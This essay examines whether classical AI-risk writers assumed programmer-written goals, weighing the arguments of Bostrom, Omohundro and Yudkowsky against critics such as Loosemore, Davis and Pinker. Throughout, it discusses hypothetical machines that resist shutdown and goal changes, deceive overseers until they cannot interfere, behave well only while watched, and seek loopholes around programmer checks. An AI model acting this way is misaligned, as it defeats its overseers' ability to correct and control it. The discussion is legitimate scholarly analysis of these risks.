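# Whether Classical AI-Risk Writing Assumed Hand-Programmed Goals

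## The risk argument and what a programmed goal could mean

Since about 2001 a small group of writers has argued that a machine far more capable than people could take control of the future away from them, or kill them, without anyone having intended it. Most of the argument concerns what goals the machine would pursue and what else it would do to achieve them. Critics say that the writers were naive about where those goals would come from, and that the danger depends on an engineer giving a superintelligent machine one badly chosen objective. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), described the feared machine as one that "relentlessly and literal-mindedly implemented its interpretation of that goal". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in a debate reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur that the worry would apply only in "a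 fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design such machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Defenders reply that the writers never assumed this. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, for instance, said in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "programmed goal" can mean at least six things, and an author can assume one of them without the others.

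Classical AI-risk writing is the body of work that made this case before large language models, mainly between 2001 and 2019. Its main authors are Eliezer Yudkowsky (*Creating Friendly AI*, 2001), Omohundro (a 2008 paper on "AI drives"), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (papers in 2003 and 2012, and the book *Superintelligence* in 2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (*Human Compatible*, 2019). The critics were mostly answering these writers, several of whom built on one another's work. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) cited Yudkowsky, and his *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, calls *Superintelligence* a "locus classicus". The end date matters because later writers could describe how large language models had turned out, while the earlier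 ones had to guess. Restatements from the 2020s help to lay out the argument, but they are weak evidence of what its first authors had in mind.

### The argument in four steps

The authors word the argument differently. Most versions fit this outline:

1. People build a machine that is good at planning, and it pursues final goals, meaning outcomes it seeks for their own sake.
2. Its final goals differ from what people want.
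3. Almost any final goal gives the machine reason to gain resources, avoid shutdown and stop anyone from altering the goal.
4. The machine is capable enough to act on those reasons against human resistance, so the outcome is bad for people and possibly fatal.

Step 2 would be easy to deny if intelligence brought good values with it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He admits minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

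The thesis does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would move any fully rational agent, a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, his colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physical machines.

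All of this concerns what is possible, but step 2 is a claim about what is likely. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this problem in a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky on the website Econlib. Yudkowsky had listed orthogonality, the convergence claim in step 3 and the possibility of very rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", accepted convergence and doubted the rapid gains. But he objected that no creature or group is automatically nice, so this is a flimsy reason to worry. The argument needs the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan seems right about the logic. Bostrom himself notes that orthogonality is a thesis about logical possibility and does not make any particular goal easy to instil. Step 2 therefore needs separate support, and the source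 of the goal matters to that support.

Step 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Omohundro (2008) opened his paper with a chess-playing robot that resists shutdown, copies itself onto other machines and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later gave a shorter version of the reasoning, that a robot that is switched off plays no chess, so the goal of playing good chess is already a reason to stay on. The robot needs no fear of death or survival instinct. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The reasoning for keeping one's goals is the same as for survival, since a machine that now aims at X can expect less X in the future if someone changes its aim to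 Y, and so has a reason to prevent the change.

Bostrom says only that "many" agents would "likely" pursue these means across a wide range of situations, and he grants that the reasons for doing so don't always apply. For example, an agent that arrives after its rivals have taken all the accessible resources may find none worth pursuing.

*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a commentary by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, makes the more basic objection that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its programmers defined, so extra computing power could never lead it to guard its own plug. This is true of a program that searches board positions. But Omohundro was talking about systems that choose actions in the world by their likely effects, and such a system can reason about its plug too. The objection therefore limits which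 machines step 1 covers but does not refute step 3 for the rest.

### The paperclip maximizer

The standard illustration of both theses is a paperclip-making machine. In 2003, Bostrom described a superintelligence "whose sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. The example illustrates orthogonality because a brilliant machine has a trivial goal. It illustrates convergence because that goal gives the machine reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, even if it hates no one. It could make more paperclips with more matter, including the matter in human bodies. People might switch it off and stop it from making more, so it has reason to deceive them until they can no longer interfere.

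A modest goal may not make an agent safer. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them, because each count slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. If using extra resources has no downside for the agent and no other action would better serve its goal, it has no reason to stop checking or to stop acquiring resources for more checks.

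Later in the 2003 paper, Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who "make a big mistake in designing" the machine's goal system, with a paperclip maximizer as one possible result. He does not say that any of them asked for paperclips, though readers often take the example to be about a carelessly given order. Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson was instead that the makers tried to give the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settled on something that looks arbitrary to people.

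Philosophers and researchers who later restated the argument give different reasons why step 2 is likely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) starts from the difficulty of specifying what we want, using the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives that difficulty as one reason among several. People may also choose a harmful goal because it is useful for a while, as when a company builds a machine solely to maximize revenue. And a machine may come out of training with a goal other than the one its makers trained it on. Bostrom himself remarked in 2012 that a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one with humane values. The Midas example comes closest to the picture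 that the critics attack, because someone has to state the goal, whereas Grace's worry about training concerns a goal that nobody chose.

### Rules, training objectives and acquired goals

The difference between these reasons depends on what the programmers write. The makers of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could write a rule that runs the brush when the floor sensor detects dust. The rule specifies the behaviour directly, and the robot can follow it without any representation of a clean floor. Grace imagines a house-tidying machine made entirely of reflexes like this one. No part of it searches for ways to make the house tidy, so she would not expect it to discover strange new ones.

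The makers could instead write a training objective, which is a formula that scores behaviour, and leave the behaviour to an automatic procedure. Suppose the score is the weight of dust the robot collects in one run. The robot's controller starts as a large set of random numbers. After each run, the procedure estimates which small changes to the numbers would have raised the score and makes those changes. This repeats, perhaps millions of times. The makers have then written the scoring formula but none of the numbers that control the trained robot.

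The robot's acquired goal is whatever it steers toward after training, which may or may not match the score. In the training rooms, several aims would have earned the same points: collecting dust, leaving the floor clean, or making the "bin full" light come on. The makers learn which aim the robot picked up only in situations where these aims would lead it to act differently. If it tips over a plant pot and collects the soil, it is doing what the score rewards, and the fault is that somebody wrote the score badly. If it covers the bin sensor with a sock to turn on the light, it is pursuing something its makers never wrote down, and a better description of dust would not have helped. Training may also leave the robot with nothing that deserves to be called a goal. Grace guessed in 2022 that the machine-learning systems of the day were closer to bundles of reflexes.

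Writing a goal down and training one into a machine also invite different mistakes. Grace observes that a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, while a system trained on photographs almost never does. Someone listing human values from memory could similarly forget boredom, and she suspects that writing the values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it did when she wrote. Her comparison is a good reason to worry less about omissions, but it is little help in judging whether a machine that can recognise human values will also adopt them.

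### Six claims in one phrase

Authorship is the claim that programmers write the content of the machine's goal themselves. The vacuum cleaner example shows how this claim can be false even when programmers write every line of the training code. It can also be false in a case Bostrom mentioned in 2012, where a digital mind made by copying a human brain might inherit that human's motives.

Singleness is the claim that the machine has one simple goal and nothing to weigh against it. Bostrom's machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay fits this description. Omohundro said in his talk that "realistic situations will have conflicting goals" and gave the example of a chess player that must also play checkers. The player needs a way to trade one game against the other, and he proposed a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number.

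Fixity is the claim that the goal does not change once the machine is running. This could be true because the builders made the goal unchangeable, or because the machine protects a goal that it could change, for the reason given in step 3. Bostrom and Omohundro both offer the second explanation but allow exceptions. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals to make a promise believable, or drop a part of them that takes too many resources to store. Russell's "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective for the machine to optimize, combines fixity with authorship.

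Explicitness is the claim that the goal is in an identifiable part of the machine that someone could read or replace. Omohundro thought that the first builders might leave the goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm", and that a self-improving machine would later write them out clearly to protect them. In 2003, Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal, arguing that such a machine would stay friendly if it started out friendly.

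Literalism is the claim that the machine follows the wording of its goal and ignores what its makers meant. In Pinker's example, a machine whose goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. He thinks this could happen only if the machine could not interpret what people mean. But a machine that understands its makers' intentions might still ignore them if serving them is not among its goals.

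In Yudkowsky's most quoted story on the subject, from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man has a device that makes chosen outcomes happen. He uses it to try to increase the distance between his mother and the centre of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The device takes no English input and understands nothing, so it can't have misread a request. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the story as proof that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that he had meant it to be about what one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

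Coherence is the claim that the machine's choices all follow one consistent ranking of outcomes. Omohundro's example of a failure is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so spends time and energy going round in circles. Grace treats coherence as a matter of degree, with an ordinary thermostat at one end of the scale and, toward the other, a system that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. She argues that the case for step 3 relies on the machine being near that second end, since a less coherent machine can favour an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about.

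In some familiar cases, only some of these claims are true. A person can weigh work, family and sleep against one another fairly consistently, even though nobody wrote that person's goals. Bostrom doubted in 2003 that people have any single top goal. Somebody set a thermostat's goal, but that goal has no wording to take literally.

| Case | Authorship | Singleness | Fixity | Explicitness | Literalism | Coherence |
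|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No, anyone can turn the dial | Yes, the dial setting | No | Trivially |
| Adult human | No | No | No | Mostly not | Rarely | In part |
| Trained robot vacuum | Of the score only | Unknown before testing | Yes, if training has ended | No | No | Unknown before testing |
| Paperclip maximizer, as in Bostrom's 2003 paper | Unclear: programmers err, but nobody asks for paperclips | Yes | Yes, the machine resists change | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

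A passage in which programmers choose a machine's goal is therefore evidence about who the author thought would set the goal. It does not by itself show that the author expected the machine to misread the goal or to have only one.

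## Early critics of the literal-minded machine, 2010 to 2016

Before Pinker and LeCun took the objection to a general audience, people closer to the field had argued over versions of it for years. Most of them were answering the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's employer, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2010 and 2012, the critics who mentioned hand-written goals were mainly talking about the institute's plan for making AI safe. By 2014, critics were instead saying that the dangerous machine itself had hand-written goals and followed them stupidly.

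### Two critics of the Singularity Institute

Ben Goertzel, who led an AI project called OpenCog, was an adviser to the institute and had earlier held the title of Director of Research there. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he disputed the belief that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out humanity by accident. He complained that he could not find the argument for this belief written out anywhere, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He therefore reconstructed the argument from what he had heard and read, and said that he was not quoting anyone.

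His reconstruction has four premises. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them. A machine that improves itself could become vastly more capable before anyone could stop it. And unless such a machine started from a provably friendly design, it would probably not respect people's right to exist.

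None of these premises involves a programmer choosing a bad goal. Drawing a mind at random from a space of minds is close to the opposite of writing its goals by hand, and values that drift are not fixed. The premise about drift may also be a misreading of the risk writers, who more often said that the values would be hard to get right in the first place and that the machine would then protect whatever values it had.

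Goertzel brought up written goals when he discussed the institute's remedy. Proving that a machine will always pursue a goal requires a mathematically precise statement of that goal, and he doubted that anyone could define "safety" or "friendliness" so precisely. He thought people grasp their values mainly through practice, empathy and remembered episodes, and can put little of this into words. He thought a machine would probably learn these values best by dealing with people. He wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. So he did attribute explicit, human-written goals to the institute, but as features of the safe machine it hoped to build. He found the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible" and had more doubts about the other three.

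Two years later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute to donors. He posted it on LessWrong, where it became the most-upvoted article, according to the forum's reference page *Holden Karnofsky*. Unlike Goertzel, he cited particular texts. He took the institute to be saying that an advanced AI would probably have a utility function and try to maximize it, and that the function would be unfriendly unless someone took great care. This attributes coherence to the machine, and also some explicitness, since he wrote of a central function driving it.

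Karnofsky thought that the institute had assumed all this without arguing for it. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. The user can reject it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into accepting it. He called such a program a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given their data, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to a person, who decides. He believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software and that advanced AI would probably be no different.

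Karnofsky had a point about the texts. Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, but offers no argument to anyone who doubts that advanced AI will be like that. Yudkowsky had written that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and said it did not address the comparison to ordinary software. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern later gave a different answer, arguing that tools would be less capable and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method in the robot vacuum example. If he is right, people will build agents even though tools are safer. His argument is about demand and does not depend on anyone writing the agent's goal by hand.

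Karnofsky mentioned hand-designed goals while replying to an objection. He granted that some routes to advanced AI might not allow a tool mode, for example if someone copied and enhanced a human mind without understanding how it worked. But he said most of those routes would also rule out the institute's own theory, which required "manual, transparent, intentional design of a utility function". Of the critics discussed here, he was the first to say explicitly that the institute's work depended on hand-designed goals, and like Goertzel, he was referring to its proposed remedy. He was also more pessimistic about such a design than the people he was criticising, putting the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the function.

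The distinction between remedy and danger matters because a person can think that only a carefully designed goal would be safe and still expect the first advanced AI to lack one. At least one person on MIRI's side seems to have thought this way. In notes from an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, hosted by Open Philanthropy (2013), a speaker explaining MIRI's choices says that the fastest route to advanced AI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasts this with what someone would build if they were thinking about safety from the beginning.

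One of Karnofsky's shorter arguments comes closer to the later charge. He suspected that in practice there might be no distinction between making a program intelligent and making it friendly. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. A program that behaved badly would count as unintelligent, and its makers would fix it. This seems plausible for behaviour the makers can see and judge, but it is less reassuring about a machine that behaves well while it is watched and differently once it has more power.

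### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned a similar thought into an argument that the feared machine could not exist. Richard Loosemore, who taught at Wells College in New York State, gave the paper at an AI symposium at Stanford. The "nanny" comes from a 2012 New Yorker article by Gary Marcus, who suggested that an all-powerful computer with the task of maximizing human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In earlier writing, Loosemore had said that a machine so confused about pleasure would be just as confused about electricity and weapons, and so would never have become powerful. The 2014 paper has a more careful version:

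1. The machine is capable enough that nobody can stop it, so it must understand the world very well, including people and what they mean.
2. A machine that understands this much also knows that its own reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its information goes out of date, and limited computing power forces it to cut some lines of thought short.
3. It concludes that making people happy requires drugging them against their will. Its makers protest that they meant nothing of the kind, and the evidence is on their side.
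4. In the story, the machine goes ahead anyway. Loosemore thinks it could do this only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. The machine knows that its conclusions are not beyond question. Its design therefore contradicts itself, and a machine clever enough to be dangerous would notice the contradiction and repair it.

Loosemore expected the repair to make the machine safe. In a later version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that the machine would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

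The first part of the argument, the complaint about literal-minded machines, is older than Goertzel's post, as Loosemore himself showed. In 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard said the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. But the goal in Yudkowsky's scenario came from a neural network that had learned from pictures to recognise smiling people, not from a definition of happiness written by a programmer.

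Loosemore added a description of the design he thought the risk writers had in mind, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". In this design, each basic symbol stands for some identifiable thing in the world, and the machine reasons by combining symbols into statements. Its goals are statements of the same kind, and a utility function determines which states of the world it prefers. Loosemore contrasted this with a system in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its values would be spread across the system, and context would affect all of its decisions. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of this second design, and said that no machine of the logical kind had anything like human abilities.

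According to this diagnosis, the risk writers make most of the six claims. They assume that the machine has explicit goals programmed by its makers, and that it reads those goals literally, pursues them coherently and will not reconsider them. The diagnosis does not attribute to them the claim that the machine has only one goal, since Loosemore's logical machine can have several.

The texts Loosemore cites support him unevenly. An FAQ by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, describes a superintelligence "programmed to maximize human happiness" that finds it easier to rewire people's brains than to build a good society. Programmers write the goal in this example, and a reader could reasonably think the machine takes it literally. Loosemore's best evidence for literalism is *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which compares a superintelligence to a "Golem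 Genie" that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. Omohundro is weak support, since he had said that the type of system did not matter to him. Yudkowsky's smiley faces come from a trained network. Loosemore allows for this by saying that a logical machine can have neural networks attached for jobs such as vision, but the passages he quotes do not show that the rest of Yudkowsky's machine is logical.

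When Loosemore posted the paper on LessWrong, a commenter replied that the scenarios it criticized were "merely illustrative". The worry was that there would be many ways to fail and that nobody could list them all in advance. This is partly fair, but Loosemore's complaint was that the examples all fail for the same reason, because the machine ignores nearly everything it knows when it judges a plan. If that is true, a longer list of similar examples would not help.

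### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, had answered Loosemore's earlier writing in 2013 in the post "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers had meant, probably better than they did, but denied that this would make it do what they meant. Its understanding is part of its beliefs about the world, and its goals determine how it acts on those beliefs. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can know that its makers regret building it and still have no reason to stop.

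Bensinger replied to the obvious fix, which is to give the machine the goal of doing what its makers mean. He argued that someone has to put that goal into an early version of the machine, before it is clever enough to understand the instruction. If the makers get "what we mean" slightly wrong at that stage, the later, cleverer version will see the mistake but have no motive to correct it. The makers also cannot consult the finished superintelligence while they are building its predecessor.

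The basic distinction between understanding what someone wants and wanting it too is sound. A good chess player works out what her opponent is trying to do and uses that knowledge to stop him. Loosemore's seven billion examples include plenty of people who understand exactly what their victims want. Loosemore's argument therefore fails where it infers that a machine that continues despite the protest must believe itself infallible. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* likewise argued that a machine can treat all its beliefs as possibly mistaken without treating its goal that way, because the goal is not one of its beliefs.

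The distinction does not answer Loosemore's other argument so easily. He proposed adding code that checks the machine's plans with its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and thought it a very good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. The two men seem to have had different checks in mind. Yudkowsky's check sets an outcome, the programmers' satisfaction, which the machine can bring about by any effective means. Loosemore's restricts which actions the machine may take and in what order, so rewiring the programmers first would violate it. Loosemore's question is a good one, but he did not show how to build a restriction that a much cleverer machine could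 not get around. His argument from self-contradiction does not help here, since a machine can look for loopholes without contradicting itself.

The dispute also depends on how the machine stores its goal. If its makers define happiness early on, perhaps with a formula or a small network, and the machine keeps that definition separate from what it learns later, it can become an expert on human happiness while pursuing something else. This is the case Bensinger describes. If the goal instead refers to the machine's best current understanding of happiness, then better understanding does change what the machine pursues, and Loosemore is right that the dopamine drip would be a strange mistake. Bensinger could reasonably ask how anyone would build such a goal and be sure that it worked, but that question concerns how difficult the task is. His distinction shows that a machine could understand people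 without caring about them, but not how often machines would turn out that way.

Bensinger's post also describes programmers writing the early machine's utility function and finding the right lines of code. So although he rejected the idea that the machine misreads its instructions, he did picture people programming its goals. The post is a good source for the claim that the risk writers never assumed literalism, but a poor one for the claim that they never assumed hand-written goals.

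### Davis's review of *Superintelligence*

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the question of authorship more directly in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He praised its survey of the possible routes to superintelligence, but objected to the belief that intelligence would be fairly easy to achieve and ethics very hard. He quoted Bostrom as saying that a definition of a moral term would have to "bottom out" in the AI's programming language, and ultimately in machine operations and memory addresses. Davis thought this resembled the 1960s arguments that a computer could never be intelligent because it only manipulates registers. Bostrom also cited the difficulty of computer vision to show how hard it would be to program ethics, and Davis pointed out that vision is one of the problems Bostrom assumed AI would solve.

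The quotation shows Bostrom considering a programmer who must define moral terms in code, so it supports authorship and explicitness. But it is a single passage, and Bostrom also considered other ways of giving a machine its goals, including reinforcement learning. Davis's summary of the book's paperclip examples changes one detail. In the book, the machine's final goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, but Davis describes a machine that someone has "instructed" and that "hears" the order for a million. His wording makes the examples sound like commands taken too literally, although a machine could hear a command without adopting it as its goal. Miles Brundage, another reviewer, complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that mischaracterizations of Bostrom's ideas "abound", but he did not single out Davis there.

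Davis's positive argument resembled Loosemore's. He argued that a machine that is good at manipulating people has to understand what they consider moral, or it will give itself away. He could not see why it would be technically difficult to get a machine that understands human morality to follow it. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whom the machine could not manipulate, and instructing it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine would learn what they were like from their biographies.

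MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) accused Davis of overstating several of Bostrom's claims, but called the review one of the more substantive critiques of its core assumptions. On ethics, MIRI repeated the answer to Loosemore that people can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. It then tested Davis's proposal with Gandhi as the admirable person. If programmers build the rule in before the machine is very capable, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves and may do it badly. If they wait and ask a capable machine for help, they need some reason to trust its answer.

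The reply also answered the comparison with vision well. Engineers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at recognising objects, but people disagree about ethics and so cannot measure progress in the same way. A machine that is poor at ethics may also be just as powerful, so its makers could have a dangerous machine before they noticed the fault. These points hold even if the machine learns its values from examples. But the problem of defining Gandhi in code arises only if programmers have to write the definition, and Davis proposed to avoid that by letting the machine read. He still needed to explain how the machine's knowledge of Gandhi's views would come to control its actions.

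### The reinforcement-learning thread

Loosemore, who refers to the 2014 symposium paper as his own, made what looks like the opposite charge in a later LessWrong post, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* He said that people who warned about AI kept returning to scenarios in which reinforcement learning controls the whole machine. He objected only to this "global" use of the method, not to its use as one component among others.

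A reader who checked found nothing about reinforcement learning in MIRI's description of its mission, and only a suggestion in its technical agenda that the method might be one part of how an AI works. He looked up every index entry for the term in *Superintelligence* and found the same suggestion. Loosemore told him to pick any scenario he liked. Another defender said he could not think of a single scenario that even mentioned reinforcement learning, and gave *Superintelligence* and Omohundro's paper as examples. That was an overstatement, since the first reader had already found mentions of it in *Superintelligence*.

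When pressed, Loosemore explained that he was describing what defenders said in conversation. He thought the published scenarios were easy to fix, because the programmers could add a top-level goal that limits what the machine may do in pursuit of its other goals. When he raised this, he said, defenders always changed the story to one in which the machine had developed through reinforcement learning and nobody had explicitly programmed what controls it. He named two people who had argued this way, though he was not sure he remembered one of them correctly. The defender answered that this amounted to two conversations, which is weak evidence for a claim about what nearly everyone assumed.

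Still, if Loosemore remembered correctly, those two people did not think the danger depended on a hand-written goal. Loosemore's proposed fix needs someone who can write a goal into the machine, but in reinforcement learning people write only the reward. The idea dates from at least 2006, so it was not invented later to escape an objection. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) quotes Yudkowsky describing the difficulty he had raised as "general to supervised learning and reinforcement". Hibbard, whose own proposal relied on both methods, answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

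## The objections of Pinker, LeCun and Zador

Pinker, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador brought the objection to many more readers than Loosemore or Davis did. Pinker made his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), extended it in a chapter for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), and returned to it in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. LeCun and Zador made theirs in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American. Pinker thinks the feared machine is nearly a contradiction in terms. LeCun thinks someone could build a machine with a dangerous objective, but that nobody competent would, and that people could correct the mistake if it happened.

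### Pinker's two premises

Pinker starts by separating intelligence from motivation. In the Popular Science adaptation of his book, he describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal has to come from somewhere else. People are clever and also want to dominate their rivals, he argues, because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both traits in the same brain. A machine that engineers designed need not have that desire. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although Pinker uses it against the risk writers. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that clever machines will crave power because people do. But it does not answer the instrumental convergence argument, according to which a machine with no desire for power would still have reasons to acquire it.

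He also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have vastly more of. He thinks of it as a collection of modules, each with knowledge of some domain, and says that a system can gain such knowledge only by interacting with the world, as fast as the world responds. To get faster chips, a machine would still need factories, energy and imported materials. These objections are to step 4 of the risk argument, about capability, and would apply equally whatever the machine's goal was and however it got that goal.

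Pinker then turns to what he regards as a newer fear, that people would give a machine a goal and it would pursue the goal at the expense of everything else. He lists the dam, the paperclips, the dopamine drip and several similar stories, and calls them self-refuting because they depend on two premises:

1. The designers are gifted enough to build an all-knowing and all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it.
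2. The machine is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so stupid that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in *Possible Minds*, Pinker draws on history to doubt that designers would be so reckless. He points out that rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accident statistics and changed their rules and designs. He complains that the risk writers ignore this history and imagine that engineers will one morning hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

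This is Pinker's best argument because it gives a reason to expect care instead of assuming it. However, the care he describes came after the accidents. LeCun made a similar comparison with jet aircraft in an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, and the magazine's editors added a note that aviation became safe through trial and error that killed thousands of passengers. Learning from accidents works when society survives them, and the risk writers worry about one it would not survive. Tests before release would help, but only if the machine behaves the same way afterwards. Bostrom's 2003 paperclip maximizer had a reason to deceive people until they could no longer interfere with it. Nobody in that story needs to give the machine control of the universe, because it takes control itself.

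Pinker objects to the premise about the machine's stupidity on the grounds that interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a superintelligent machine could not take its orders absurdly literally. This is a good objection to stories in which the machine misunderstands a request, but it does not answer Bensinger's point that a machine can understand a request without caring about it. That point is harder for Pinker to answer than it was for Loosemore, because Pinker has already said that being smart is different from wanting something.

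Pinker also objects to the assumption that a machine would have a single goal. He says that intelligence consists of choosing the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals, so engineers could not forget to install that ability. In the exchange that Aaronson (2022) published on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and explained that "attain a goal" was shorthand for balancing many goals that trade off against one another. He complained that the standard risk scenario gives a future machine some "preposterously generic single goal", such as curing cancer.

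Omohundro had also said that realistic situations involve conflicting goals, so Pinker is right that a machine with only one goal would be unusual. But a machine can weigh only the goals it has. If its goals are to make paperclips and to make staples, it can be very good at trading one against the other and still give no weight to the people in its way. This follows from Pinker's own view that goals come from outside intelligence. To conclude that a machine with many goals would be safe, he must also claim that its makers would include enough of the right ones. That depends on how careful and skilful they are, so the argument from conflicting goals relies on the argument about designers.

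Aaronson disputed a different part of Pinker's case, the claim that the idea of superintelligence is incoherent. He asked readers to imagine software that simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed, along with similar simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others. These minds would outthink everyone else without pursuing arbitrary goals. Pinker answered that speed is of limited use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson replied that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through those possibilities. Both were arguing about how powerful a machine could be, and no programmer had written the goals in Aaronson's example.

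Pinker objects to the idea that an AI would pursue a single goal and interpret it literally, and he would object just as strongly if the machine had learned its disastrous goal from data. Some of his wording does sound as if he is accusing AI-risk writers of assuming that programmers write the goal. He repeatedly says that people "give" the machine its goal, and in 2022 he wrote that a goal "must be exogenously built into a system". But in the same essay he says that natural selection built many goals into people, so he doesn't think the builder has to be a programmer. One of the scenarios on his list concerns a machine that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces. In the *Possible Minds* chapter he traces the whole problem to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the warning he quotes from Wiener is about a machine that learns and makes decisions based on what it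 has learned.

The writer Phil Torres accused Pinker of misrepresenting some of the people he cited in the book's chapter on existential threats, and Pinker rejected the accusation. One quotation in the Popular Science version is misleading. To support his view that AI safety is ordinary engineering, Pinker quotes Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers simply talk about building bridges, and never about "building bridges that don't fall down". Russell thinks that AI researchers are building their machines on the wrong plan, but the quotation makes him seem to agree with Pinker. This weakens Pinker's account of expert opinion, but his two premises don't depend on Russell's support.

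### The Facebook debate

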